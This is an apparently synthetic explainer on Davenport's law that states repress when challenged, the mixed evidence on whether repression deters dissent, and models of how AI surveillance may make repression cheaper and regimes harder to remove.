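# The law of coercive responsiveness and AI-enabled repression

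## What is the law of coercive responsiveness?

The law of coercive responsiveness is a generalisation in political science that when people challenge a state, the state generally responds with more repression. The political scientist Christian Davenport named it in *State Repression and Political Order* (2007), after reviewing about forty years of statistical research on why governments use coercion against people in their own territory. It describes an average tendency across many countries and years, and does not predict how harsh the response to any one protest will be or whether the response will work.

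Bangladesh in 2024 is a recent example. Students began protesting after the High Court reinstated an unpopular quota system for public service jobs. The United Nations human rights office, OHCHR (2025), later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died between 1 July and 15 August, and that security forces shot the vast majority of them. It also found an official policy to attack and violently repress the protesters and their sympathisers. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina still stepped down that summer after 15 years in power, according to UN Geneva's *Bangladesh protests probe reveals top leaders led brutal repression* (2025). Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that Iran's security forces also met the mass protests of 2025 and 2026 with killings "on a massive scale in all provinces". Unlike Hasina's government, the Islamic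 Republic was still in place when the UN mission reported in September 2026.

Davenport's law covers what the two governments did. What the force achieved is a separate question, on which researchers agree far less.

### What counts as repression and as dissent

Davenport defines state repression as the actual or threatened use of physical sanctions against a person or organisation within a state's territory. The sanctions are meant to penalise the target and to deter activities or beliefs that officials see as a challenge to government personnel, practices or institutions. The definition draws on Robert Goldstein's 1978 history of political repression in the United States. It covers violations of free speech, assembly and association, breaches of due process, and attacks on personal integrity (torture, disappearance, political imprisonment and killing).

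Davenport lists spying alongside bans, arrests, torture and mass killing, even though the word "physical" fits surveillance badly. Davenport deliberately counts covert and non-violent coercion as well as open and violent coercion. Militias and death squads count too when they act for the state. Governments choose from all these forms, so Davenport calls it a critical error to study only one. A researcher who looks only at killings will miss a government's shift from killing to mass arrest.

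The definition of repression excludes ordinary policing of theft and violent crime. It also excludes poverty and inequality, however much harm they do, and violations of economic and social rights. An act can count as repression even if it is legal or fails to achieve its aim. Other scholars define repression more narrowly. In *Book Talk* (Davenport and Appel 2022), an interview about a later book, co-author Benjamin Appel describes it as large-scale violent activity by a government against its own people, which would exclude most surveillance.

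Dissent is collective action outside official channels, such as protests, strikes and riots, that puts pressure on a government. *The States Must Be Crazy* (Davenport and Loyle 2012) presents dissent and repression as mirror images. Dissidents try to bring about change by making it harder to govern, and authorities try to protect the existing order by making it harder to act collectively.

Davenport's definition includes repression that occurs before any dissent. Responsive repression follows dissent, as when police fire on a march. Preventive repression aims to stop dissent before it happens, through surveillance, bans on assembly and early arrests. The statistical studies behind the law deal almost entirely with responsive repression.

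### How researchers measure them

Some researchers count repressive events in a given period, such as arrests, executions and curfews, usually from newspaper reports. Others use human rights reports and government records to give each country a yearly score for how severe repression was and how many people it reached. Event counts closely track the back-and-forth between a state and its challengers. A yearly score can cover practices as different as imprisonment and mass killing, but it doesn't show which of them changed.

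Davenport describes three known biases in newspaper counts. Editors pass over small events, which cost more to cover relative to the interest they attract. They drop long-running events, also to save money, and leave out events when the paper has no space. Using newswires and local papers reduces these biases but does not remove them. Newspaper counts may also overrepresent protests that police attack, because these are more newsworthy than protests police leave alone. This possible bias, which Davenport does not raise, would make the law look stronger than it is.

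Human rights organisations avoid much of this, since they look specifically for state abuses and have their own networks of witnesses. But they say little about what the state's challengers did, so scholars who use their reports to measure repression still rely on newspapers to measure dissent.

Another weakness is that most studies compare whole countries year by year. If farmers protest in one province in March and the police raid a student union in the capital in October, a country-year dataset records dissent and repression together, although the two may be unrelated. Yearly data also don't show how quickly the authorities reacted.

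### The repression calculus

Researchers of the 1950s to 1970s tended to treat repression as a pathology, something that autocracies or poor countries did because they could not govern otherwise. Later researchers treated it as a decision that leaders make. In this account, which may be called the repression calculus, leaders are likely to repress when the benefits exceed the costs, their other means of control look poor and coercion seems likely to succeed. When the opposite holds, Davenport writes, researchers expect little or no repression.

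The benefits of coercion include ending dissent and keeping the leader in power. The costs include the resources used and the risk of removal from office. The alternatives include persuasion, material rewards and economic development. Dissent increases the benefits because leaders gain more from coercion when they face a challenge. It can also lower the costs, since citizens who feel threatened accept harsh measures more readily. By the same reasoning, anything that made surveillance or policing cheaper, including AI, should make repression more likely, but this is an inference, as Davenport does not discuss AI.

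Davenport pointed out in 2007 that no one had systematically investigated whether repression keeps leaders in power, or rigorously explained how much cost a leader will tolerate. *Tenure through Tyranny?* (Davenport, RezaeeDaryakenari and Wood 2022) gave a partial answer by following leaders month by month in 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006. Leaders who repressed less than the size of a challenge would normally call for were more vulnerable to coups, and those who repressed far more were more likely to fall to revolution. This evidence suggests that the benefit of repression depends on how well it matches the challenge.

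### The law and its basis

Davenport states the law cautiously, writing that authorities "generally" employ repression when people challenge the status quo, and so "there appears to be" a law. He bases this on the statistical studies in the review, all of which found that more dissent went with more repression, across different periods, countries and measures of both conflict and repression. Few relationships in political science are so consistent. Davenport traces the idea to Kautilya in ancient India and to Machiavelli and Hobbes in Europe, who all thought that rulers should meet threats with force.

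The studies agree only that the effect is positive. They can still differ on its size, and none of them implies that every protest meets with force. Many also rely on the same kinds of source, so a bias in newspaper coverage could affect a whole group of them. Even so, *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment*, a conference paper, treats the law as a truism that almost every political science article on repression mentions.

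Davenport (2007), in *Licensing Repression*, published the same year as the review, calls this pattern the "Law of Coercive Monopolization" and states it more strongly: "dissent sometimes responds to repression, but repression always responds to dissent". "Always" is stronger than the review's "generally", and stronger than the article's own evidence supports, as the American figures below show.

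### The punishment puzzle

The other half of that sentence, that dissent only sometimes responds to repression, summarises a much less orderly body of results. If repression raises the cost of protest, there should be less protest after it. Davenport lists studies that reached almost every possible conclusion:

- Repression reduced dissent (Hibbs, 1973).
- Repression increased dissent (Lichbach and Gurr, 1981; Francisco, 1996).
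- The relationship had the shape of an inverted U, so that dissent was highest at middling levels of repression and lower at both extremes (Muller, 1985).
- The effect was sometimes negative and sometimes positive (Gupta and Venieris, 1981; Rasler, 1996; Moore, 1998).
- There was no effect (Gurr and Moore, 1997).

Dissent consistently raises repression, but repression has no consistent effect on dissent. Davenport calls this mismatch the punishment puzzle. Some of the disagreement among studies may come from what they measured. Davenport and Loyle cite research in which repression affects dissent only after a delay, and other research in which it reduces violent dissent while non-violent dissent grows. A study that looked for an immediate fall in all dissent would miss both effects. These explanations could account for part of the puzzle, but Davenport and Loyle do not treat it as solved,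 and they take the mixed findings as their starting point.

### What remained unknown

The studies that established the law did little to explain it. Davenport admits that researchers did not know what authorities perceive as a threat, which could be deaths, property damage, the size or location of a protest, or unfamiliar behaviour. A group's beliefs seem to matter as well as its actions. The United States government severely repressed the American Communist Party even though, by most accounts, the party behaved quite tamely. Davenport suggests that authorities react more strongly to groups that want to replace the leaders or the political and economic system. The conference paper on group threat adds that the same kind of group can be a major threat in one country and a minor annoyance in another, depending on the other groups active there.

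Researchers also knew little about why governments choose repression over persuasion or payment. In practice, governments combine these methods. In the mid-1930s American officials improved conditions for workers through the Wagner Act, which protected trade unions, while purging the labour movement of its most radical members. During the McCarthy era they relied more on public denunciation in hearings of the House Un-American Activities Committee than on mass arrests. Separate groups of scholars study coercion, propaganda and material benefits, and Davenport warns that this division can lead them to mistake a change of method for a reduction in control. A fall in arrests may mean that a government has loosened its control or that it now uses other means.

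Governments keep using repression even though it works only some of the time. To study why, Davenport and Loyle examined fifteen American policing organisations' records from 1968 to 1973 on the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group that wanted to secede. They found a long-term plan to eliminate the group, and found that particular agents were engaged in a crusade against Black radicals. These officials responded to short-term failure with more repression. One group in one democracy cannot settle why governments in general persist, but the case shows how repression can continue without evidence that it reduces protest.

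A broader study, *The Death and Life of State Repression* (Davenport and Appel, 2023), also supports this. It analysed spells of severe repression between 1976 and 2006 and concluded that repression is "sticky", slow to change and largely unresponsive to new information. In the interview, Davenport said that leaders probably weigh the options at the beginning and then listen only to the people in the room. This fits poorly with the idea that leaders update their calculations as events unfold. Because the book covers only severe cases, its conclusion may describe the largest campaigns of violence better than everyday policing.

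### Democracy as a restraint

The second main finding in Davenport's review is that democracy generally lowers repression, which scholars call the domestic democratic peace. Voters can remove leaders who use force, democratic values discourage it, and elections give people another way to press their grievances. Only the highest levels of democracy seem to reduce repression, however, and some researchers find that mixed regimes repress more than full autocracies. *The Promise of Democratic Pacification*, Davenport's study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996, found that movement towards democracy tended to increase both killing and political restrictions, although the 2023 book reports that democratisation helps to end the most severe spells. In a book on the same 137 countries, Davenport (2007) concluded that political conflict can overwhelm the restraining effect of even established democracy.

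### Repression without prior dissent

*Licensing Repression* addresses a gap in the evidence for the law, namely that governments often act against challenges that have not yet occurred. Davenport argues that leaders "license" such repression by declaring a threat in speeches, hearings and laws, which makes coercion politically easier. The article tests this with counts of American government sanctions, including political bans and mass arrests, for the 140 quarters from 1948 to 1982. It compares the effect of dissent with the effect of periods in which officials proclaimed a domestic or international threat.

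Dissent and political threat were both associated with more sanctions. Each additional riot or armed attack in a quarter went with about 1.4 per cent more sanctions, and each additional strike or demonstration with about 0.7 per cent more. The domestic threat periods had larger effects, with roughly two to four times as many sanctions as the baseline Truman and McCarthy years. Davenport concludes that political threats outweigh dissent, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets one event against a period of several years. At the estimated rate, fifty more riots or attacks in a quarter would also double the number of sanctions. The threat variable is also only a label for a historical period, so its estimated effect includes that of anything else that changed between periods. The effects were largest in the Carter and Reagan years, where Davenport had expected weaker ones. When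 Davenport analyses the periods separately, dissent has no detectable effect on repression in the earliest one.

Even so, the study shows that a government's use of coercion can rise and fall for reasons other than the amount of protest it faces. It cannot show how much protest earlier coercion had prevented, because a newspaper count doesn't include protests that never took place. The political scientists Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad later developed their challenge to the law from this problem.

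## Does dissent cause repression once prevention is counted?

The studies behind Davenport's law compared observed dissent with observed repression. Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that this comparison cannot show whether dissent causes repression, because governments and dissidents each act on what they expect the other to do. Using a method meant to account for these expectations, they found that dissent increases repression in democracies but has no detectable effect on it elsewhere.

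### Why a correlation cannot settle the matter

Suppose ten groups in a country want to protest. The police arrest the organisers of six in advance, three stay at home because they expect violence, and one marches. A dataset based on news reports will record one protest. It will miss the arrests if the police made them quietly, and it cannot record the fear that kept three groups at home. The police response to the march shows how the state treats one unusually determined group, but the state may have treated the other nine quite differently.

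Preventive repression and self-censorship both hide dissent in this example. Preventive repression makes groups less able to act or, in the case of torture and disappearances, makes people less willing to try. Citizens self-censor when they hold back because they expect force that the government has not yet used. ASU News' *When speaking out feels risky* (2025) describes a mathematical model of self-censorship in which people weigh their wish to express dissent against their fear of punishment, while an authority keeps adjusting its surveillance and penalties. A government in this position may face little dissent and use little visible force because its threats are working.

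Earlier researchers knew that dissent and repression affect each other, but their methods only partly dealt with the problem. Some replaced dissent with its likely causes, such as inequality or slow economic growth, although repressive policies can cause those too. Others estimated how dissent and repression affected each other over time, which captures feedback between events but still leaves out the protests that never happened.

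Governments also hide some of their repression. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a regime that can spend resources to conceal its actions. When concealment takes fewer resources, the regime represses more in total but reveals less, so it appears to be growing more tolerant. In records from Brazil's military dictatorship, revealed and concealed repression tended to move in opposite directions, which fits the model.

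Titova and colleagues then estimated monthly repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025, combining observed repression with surveys of what Russians thought of activists. Visible repression rose over the period, but estimated total repression stayed close to its maximum. This suggests the Russian state hid more of its repression before the full invasion of Ukraine. The estimate depends on the model correctly describing how the public draws conclusions, and on people in an autocracy answering surveys honestly.

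### What Ritter and Conrad expected

Where a government represses in advance, Ritter and Conrad expect more dissent to bring no consistent increase in responsive repression. Bans and early arrests stop the less committed groups. Those that act anyway have shown resolve, meaning a willingness to endure the harm that comes with the fight. Knowing that repression did not stop them, the government may use more force or make concessions, and researchers cannot observe the beliefs that decide which. Because governments respond in different ways, the amount of dissent no longer predicts the amount of repression across many such cases.

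Where a government has not repressed in advance, more dissent is expected to bring more repression. Fear still keeps some groups at home. But the groups that do protest have only had to overcome the expectation of force, which can take little resolve, and the authorities don't know how these groups would react to actual force. Officials often regard repression as an easy and effective way to end a challenge, so they are likely to try it.

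Governments that repress in advance apply coercion earlier, so a count of responses to protest does not include it. Neither hypothesis implies that these governments are gentler. If a government used AI to prevent more dissent, the link between observed dissent and observed repression could therefore weaken even as the government's control grew. This is an inference, as Ritter and Conrad do not discuss AI.

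### Rain as an instrument

To test the hypotheses, Ritter and Conrad needed changes in dissent that repression had not caused. They used rain as an instrumental variable, an outside factor that isolates such changes. Rain discourages people who are undecided about protesting, and neither protesters nor governments control it. In November 2012, for example, tropical downpours reduced turnout at an anti-government rally in Bangkok.

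The first stage of the calculation uses rainfall to predict how much dissent each place would see on each day. The second relates repression to this predicted dissent instead of the recorded dissent. The method works only if rain affects repression solely through dissent, a condition statisticians call the exclusion restriction. Data alone cannot prove it, so Ritter and Conrad defend it by argument. They reason that leaders order repression and police carry it out in any weather because "the decision-maker is not the one getting wet".

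They applied the method to daily data from 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries from 1990 to 2012, and from the 48 contiguous American states from 1974 to 1995. Daily local data avoid the main weakness of the country-year studies. They measured dissent as the number of events such as demonstrations, riots and strikes in a province or state on a given day, and repression as the number of events that the authorities repressed. In the American data, repression means violence or physical force by police.

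Ritter and Conrad had no direct measure of preventive repression, much of which is secret. They used regime type as a proxy, reasoning that free media and constraining institutions discourage governments from attacking citizens without provocation. They therefore split the African sample into democracies and non-democracies, and treated the United States as relatively constrained from repressing in advance.

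The original African count of dissent left out organised events, and a wrong software command distorted the American figures for annual rainfall. Ritter and Monroe (2024) re-estimated both sets of results in a correction to *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* and reported that their conclusions stood. (Monroe previously published as Conrad.) The table gives the corrected estimates of how many additional repressed events go with one additional dissent event, with approximate ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

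| Sample | Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, all countries | Ordinary regression | 0.233 | 0.23 to 0.24 |
| Africa, all countries | Rainfall instrument | -0.088 | -0.27 to 0.09 |
| Africa, non-democracies | Rainfall instrument | 0.002 | -0.11 to 0.11 |
| Africa, democracies | Rainfall instrument | 0.271 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| United States | Ordinary regression | 0.251 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
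| United States | Rainfall instrument | 0.297 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

The ordinary regressions reproduce the law, but four more dissent events are associated with only about one more repressed event. With the instrument, the estimate for Africa as a whole is indistinguishable from zero. Non-democracies make up nearly 80 per cent of that sample, and the estimate for them is almost exactly zero. The ranges of the estimates for African democracies and non-democracies do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the United States, using the instrument changes the estimate little.

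These results are compatible with the finding that democracy generally lowers repression. A democracy can repress less than an autocracy overall and still repress more on days when it faces more protest than on its other days.

### How much the result can bear

Regime type is a rough measure of prevention. Democracies and autocracies differ in their courts, police and press as well as in how much they repress in advance, and any of these differences could produce the contrast. Ritter and Conrad report the same pattern with other measures of democracy and with a measure of media freedom, but these have the same problem. Concealment could also explain the contrast. The African data come from Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports, and if autocracies hide more of their responses to protest, those responses will seem less closely tied to dissent than they are.

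The United States is also a questionable example of a government that does little to prevent dissent. Its police and intelligence agencies used wiretaps, informants and agents provocateurs against the Republic of New Africa, the secessionist group that Davenport and Loyle studied. Davenport and Loyle's records end in 1973, a year before Ritter and Conrad's American data begin.

An estimate near zero does not show that autocrats ignore protest, and Ritter and Conrad reject that reading. The range for non-democracies allows an effect of about 0.11, nearly half the ordinary estimate for Africa. The measure also counts repressed events regardless of severity, so a government that moved from tear gas to live ammunition as protests grew would show no change if it repressed the same number of events. Because the data do not record concessions, they cannot confirm that a mixture of force and accommodation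 explains the result.

The instrument, rain, also fits the theory poorly. The first hypothesis is about groups so determined that they protest despite bans and arrests. Rain mostly changes the behaviour of people who are undecided, as Ritter and Conrad acknowledge. The estimate for non-democracies may therefore be a poor guide to how autocrats treat their most committed opponents.

Rain could also affect repression directly. Police may be slower to disperse a crowd in a downpour, or more eager to finish and go home. Ritter and Conrad accept that officers sometimes shirk but expect this to be random. Reporters may stay indoors too, which would change the recorded number of protests and police responses.

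Other researchers have raised this problem for weather instruments in general. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction. If some studies use weather to explain voting and others use it to explain income or conflict, weather could affect any outcome through many routes. Mellon also found that direct effects of plausible size are often large enough to overturn published results. Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, examined the common assumption that rain affects conflict only through farm incomes. Downstream from irrigation dams in India, incomes depended much less on rain, yet rain still predicted riots.

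If rain keeps people at home, more rain should mean less dissent. In the corrected tables, the main rainfall measure has the expected negative sign in African non-democracies, but a positive sign in African democracies and the United States, where the law appears to hold. The positive sign does not prove that rain increased protest there, because the calculation also includes each day's share of annual rainfall, and the two measures overlap. But the idea that rain keeps people at home does not explain the reversal, and the correction does not discuss it.

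The standard checks are somewhat reassuring. Rainfall passes the usual threshold for instrument strength in every sample, and the two rainfall measures give compatible answers, though this second check would miss a flaw common to both. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, replicated more than 60 studies and found that researchers often overstate the strength of their instruments when observations are clustered. Weather is clustered because one storm can soak many provinces for several days. The corrected tables mention no adjustment for clustering, so the true ranges may be wider than those above.

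There is good evidence that simple correlations misstate how dissent affects repression, but weaker evidence that prevention is what separates autocracies from democracies.

### Repression that does not follow the protests

Ritter and Conrad ask whether repression rises on the day of a protest. Davenport and Loyle's records cover one campaign over five years and log events by street address and hour. The Republic of New Africa was founded in March 1968, but the first arrests came in May, and police continued to react late. They responded at once only in March 1969, when they raided the group's anniversary meeting at New Bethel in Detroit after a shooting. Around August 1971 they made another series of arrests in Detroit, unrelated to what the group was doing at the time.

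The effects of repression varied as much as its timing. Seven days of arrests and raids in July and August 1968 did not prevent further dissent in the following weeks. The New Bethel raid, the most severe of the period, set off the group's most extensive wave of activity, which lasted until November. After a raid in Mississippi in August 1971, the group's collective action almost ended. Repression also did not moderate the group's aims, and it seems to have hastened the group's move to the South, where it wanted to found a new state.

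The case fits the law over the whole period, because a group challenged the state and the state repressed it, but it fits badly from week to week. Davenport and Loyle link the officers' persistence after each failure partly to weak oversight of Detroit's police units. They expect the public to tolerate such failures for longer under authoritarian governments than in democracies, where voters can punish leaders, but one American case is not enough to test this.

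Davenport and Appel found similar rigidity in many countries and argue that repression rarely changes unless something disturbs the ruling group. They found no evidence that public shaming, international law, sanctions or military intervention reduces it. Democratisation did reduce it, and non-violent direct action helped to bring democratisation about. Dissent may therefore end repression by changing who governs, even if it provokes more repression first.

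The law of coercive responsiveness and the finding that repression is sticky are compatible if dissent helps to start or intensify repression and officials then continue it for their own reasons. The law would then predict increases in repression better than decreases. Stickiness could also inflate the correlation behind the law, because a country with a long conflict and an entrenched security apparatus will score high on both dissent and repression every year, whether or not its officials react to new protests. Neither work tests this interpretation, but it would explain why yearly data look more orderly than the weekly record from Detroit.

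### The punishment puzzle since 2007

Research on the opposite question, how repression affects dissent, has grown quickly but reached no single answer. In *Backlash*, a preliminary draft, Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2025) coded 91 articles on responses to repression. Of the 58 that studied dissent, 60.3 per cent found that repression increased it, 25.9 per cent found that repression deterred it, and the rest found mixed effects. These shares do not show how often repression backfires in practice, because the articles came from a search for the words "backlash" or "backfire", which probably favoured studies that found a backlash.

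A survey in Zimbabwe followed people through a crackdown as it happened. Researchers interviewed 928 people, mostly in cities, before the 2018 election, then called a smaller panel five times between July and November. Each round reached between 219 and 242 people over WhatsApp, whose encryption helped protect them. Soldiers fired on protesters in Harare two days after the vote, and a wave of arrests, beatings and abductions followed. The researchers compared changes in the answers of people who had just seen or heard of repression in their community with changes in the answers of people who had not.

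Among opposition supporters and people with no party, exposure to local repression raised the stated likelihood of joining a protest by 0.54 points on a four-point scale, and exposure to local dissent raised it by 0.58. These are large changes, since the average for people exposed to neither was 0.75, just below "a little bit likely". The effect of dissent was still visible in the next round, but the effect of repression was not. Supporters of the ruling party showed little change after either.

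Emotion seems to explain the response to repression better than calculation does. In the Zimbabwean survey, people exposed to repression were less happy and felt warmer towards the opposition, and there was weaker evidence that they were angrier. Experimental evidence from Turkey after the 2013 Gezi protests also points to emotional reactions. But the Zimbabwean survey asked whether people intended to protest, not whether they had, because asking about actual protest could have endangered them. Zimbabwe's government also stayed in power and continued to repress its critics, so a regime can remain secure even when its citizens are briefly angry.

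Studies of surveillance have also produced mixed results. Hager and Krakowski (2022), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, used secret police files from Communist Poland and found that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organise protests but engaged in less sabotage. Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected three errors in the article. Cross-national data on secret police in dictatorships since the Second World War instead point towards less protest. The Polish result may be another case of dissent changing its form under repression.

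Pop-Eleches and Way's *Censorship and the Impact of Repression on Dissent* (2023) uses survey data from Moldova and finds that the effect of violent repression also depends on whether people have access to alternative sources of information. By censoring news of a beating, a government may avoid the backlash that the beating would otherwise cause.

Ritter, Sun and Tyson (2024), in an earlier draft of *Backlash*, use a formal model to work out when backlash should occur. A government represses an activist, and a bystander who has seen this decides whether to join the next protest. The model gives three routes to backlash:

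- **Anger** brings the bystander out only if protesting relieves it. Someone who is furious but expects to feel no better for marching stays at home.
- **Organisation** matters if repression makes the activist work harder and if the efforts of activist and bystander reinforce each other. Prison, for example, can give dissidents new networks.
- **Information** can reveal weakness. The bystander sees an outcome Q = θ + r + ε, where θ is the government's strength relative to the activist, r is the repression it used and ε is noise. If two governments achieve the same outcome, the one that needed more repression is probably weaker.

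These routes can operate together, because angry bystanders also give activists a reason to try harder. A rise in protest after a crackdown is therefore not enough to identify which route caused it. The model helps explain why studies of the same tactic can disagree. A beating may anger people into protesting in one country, while people in another stay home because they see no use in protesting or never hear about the beating.

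## Why might AI make repression cheaper and regimes harder to remove?

Steven Feldstein's *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) is an early statement of the case that AI favours repressive governments. Feldstein, a political scientist who had worked on human rights at the US State Department, argues that AI lowers the cost of repression and makes rulers less dependent on the people who carry it out. Other scholars have since modelled how the opposition would respond. Some go further and ask whether a ruler could automate so much of the state that it would no longer matter if police and officials refused orders.

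### Feldstein's argument

According to Feldstein, rulers who rely on force face two problems. Repression takes a lot of labour, and it needs more resources the longer it lasts. It also creates a principal-agent problem, because police, soldiers and officials may not carry out orders loyally, and a force strong enough to crush the opposition could also turn on the ruler.

AI eases both problems because it needs fewer people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied on informants equal to 1 per cent of the population. Software can monitor far more communications than informants can because it doesn't have their limits of time and attention. People who know that software is monitoring their messages may also censor themselves, which reduces the need for physical force.

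Feldstein (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, lists a third advantage, that AI is particularly effective against "external regime challenges", meaning domestic challenges from outside the ruling group. Coups accounted for 48.6 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but 13 per cent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolt and electoral defeat became the most common causes. Feldstein infers that the gravest threat to autocrats may now come from the public. AI can help a government counter that threat by identifying organisers, detecting crowds as they form and spreading disinformation before an election.

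These percentages are shares of exits, however, so they do not measure how likely an autocrat was to face a revolt. If rulers had become better at preventing coups, the share of exits due to revolt would have risen even if revolts had not become more common.

Feldstein's most detailed real case is Xinjiang, a region of western China with a large Uyghur minority. The authorities combined camera footage with phone, banking and health records, and used software to flag possible threats, whom police could then detain indefinitely. But in the same campaign they also held an estimated million or more people in camps and employed tens of thousands of security agents. The region reportedly budgeted $27 million for security-related investment projects in 2015, and over $1 billion for the first three months of 2017.

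Feldstein argues that a comparable system without AI would have cost much more, but gives no estimate. The claim is plausible, since nobody could read that many records by hand. But in Xinjiang the government used AI to control more people, not to employ fewer agents or spend less. When each additional person costs less to watch, a government may watch so many more that its total spending rises.

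### How far AI surveillance has spread

In September 2019, Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* counted at least 75 of 176 countries (43 per cent) using AI for surveillance. The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (Feldstein 2022), last updated in March 2022, counted at least 97 of 179 (54 per cent). It found public facial recognition in 78 countries, "smart policing" in 69, city-wide monitoring platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38.

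The index does not separate legitimate from illegitimate uses, so a country can appear in it without using AI against dissidents. It also depends on public sources. IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that AI video surveillance was far more widely available than the 2019 paper indicated. Both counts are best read as minimums, and some of the increase may reflect better records.

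In later work, Feldstein pays more attention to local politics and the opposition. *The Rise of Digital Repression* (Feldstein 2021) covers how leaders use technology and how civil society can respond, with case studies of the Philippines, Ethiopia and Thailand. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) asks whether these tools will speed up democratic decline in hybrid regimes and weak democracies. The answer is likely to depend on the international surveillance market, domestic politics and efforts to set new norms, which is a more conditional claim than the one Feldstein made in 2019.

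*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi 2026) argues that advanced models are now cheap enough to run that even governments with little administrative capacity can use them for repression. It introduces a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Feldstein and Joshi also write that the states using AI in 2021 were mainly a small number of repressive ones. This seems to conflict with Feldstein's own count of 75 countries in 2019, unless they mean only its use for repression.

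In 2019 Feldstein thought the risk was much greater in fragile democracies than in advanced ones, where courts and legislatures could push back. By 2026 Feldstein and Joshi had revised that view, listing the United States and Italy among countries with historically low but rising scores for digital repression. Digital repression is the use of digital technology to monitor, censor, deter or punish a government's opponents. The average score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91.

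Feldstein and Joshi call AI a big factor in this rise, but the scores cannot confirm this because they combine surveillance with censorship, disinformation and internet shutdowns. Shutdowns don't require AI, and Myanmar had at least 85 of them in 2024, according to Poetranto's *The Architecture of Digital Repression* (2026), which attributes much of the military's control to its hold over internet providers.

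Governments can also use AI against critics who have left the country. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on the companies that build the most advanced models to help curb this misuse. This appeal reflects a change in the market since 2019, when Feldstein was mainly concerned with specialised Chinese systems sold to foreign police forces. A government that misuses a general-purpose model depends on a supplier that may be able to stop it.

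### A worked example

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how AI could change a ruler's decision. Suppose ending protest is worth 100 to the ruler, and a concession would leave the ruler with a net benefit of 15. The expected value of repression is its chance of success multiplied by 100, minus its cost.

| Situation | Chance of success | Cost | Value of repression | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
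| Without AI | 0.4 | 50 | -10 | Concede |
| AI only lowers the cost | 0.4 | 30 | 10 | Concede |
| AI only raises the chance of success | 0.6 | 50 | 10 | Concede |
| AI does both | 0.6 | 30 | 30 | Repress |

With these numbers, the ruler still concedes if surveillance only gets cheaper or only gets more effective. So evidence that surveillance has become cheaper does not prove that governments will choose more of it.

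The example also assumes that AI leaves the value of concessions unchanged. A ruler who used the same data to learn what protesters wanted might find a concession worth 35, and would then still concede. The example further assumes that protesters do nothing while the ruler decides. If they learned to evade the new system and the chance of success fell back to 0.4, the ruler would go back to conceding.

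### What happens when the opposition has technology too

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) models this contest between an authoritarian government and an opposition group. It covers digital technology in general, including phones and social media. The government chooses how much preventive repression to use, r, and the opposition chooses how much effort to put into organising, p. They choose at the same time, because neither can see clearly what the other is doing.

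More preventive repression raises S(r), the probability that the government stops the opposition before it can organise. If prevention fails, more effort by the opposition raises G(p), the probability that it brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability:

[1 - S(r)] × G(p)

The government gets 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and the opposition gets the reverse. Each side's effort reduces its own payoff, but with better technology, t, additional effort reduces it less for both.

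A government represses more when it expects more organising, but an opposition organises less when it expects more repression. Better technology therefore increases preventive repression, both because it makes repression easier and because the government has to guard against an opposition that can organise more easily. The opposition's effort may rise or fall, because organising becomes easier but the opposition also expects heavier repression.

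Preventive repression rises even in a version of the model where technology helps only the opposition, because the government then faces a greater threat.

Dragu and Lupu also solve a simple version in which S(r) = r, G(p) = p, and the costs are r²/2t and p²/2t. The solution is r = t²/(1 + t²) and p = t/(1 + t²). The table applies these formulas to four levels of technology.

| Technology (t) | Chance that prevention succeeds | Opposition effort | Chance that the government falls |
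|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

In the model, as the level of technology, t, rises, the government at first becomes more likely to fall, but beyond a turning point of about 0.58 it becomes less likely to. The opposition makes the same effort when t is 0.5 as when it is 2, but at the higher level it rarely gets as far as organising. The turning point could explain why people saw the internet as a threat to dictators during the Arab Spring of 2011 and later as a help to them. But t has no real-world unit, so we cannot use the model to tell which side of the turning point a country is on.

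The result also depends on the technology. If it lowers only the government's costs, the chance that the government falls always declines. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition may be such a technology, since it offers opposition groups little. General-purpose AI models seem closer to the two-sided case because activists can use them too, although this is an inference. Feldstein and Joshi stress such uses, but their examples from Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office, involve smartphones and social media more than AI.

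The model's main weakness is its assumption that repression only discourages the opposition. In some research on the punishment puzzle, anger at a crackdown brings more people into the streets. If surveillance and early arrests caused that kind of anger, better technology would protect governments less than the model predicts. The government in the model also cannot make concessions.

### Less protest, fewer crackdowns and more repression

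The most violent abuses tend to happen after people have mobilised, while governments more often use surveillance and censorship to prevent mobilisation. Dragu and Lupu point out that killings and mass arrests of protesters could become rarer because governments had become better at preventing protest. A fall in violent abuse would not necessarily mean that governments respected human rights more.

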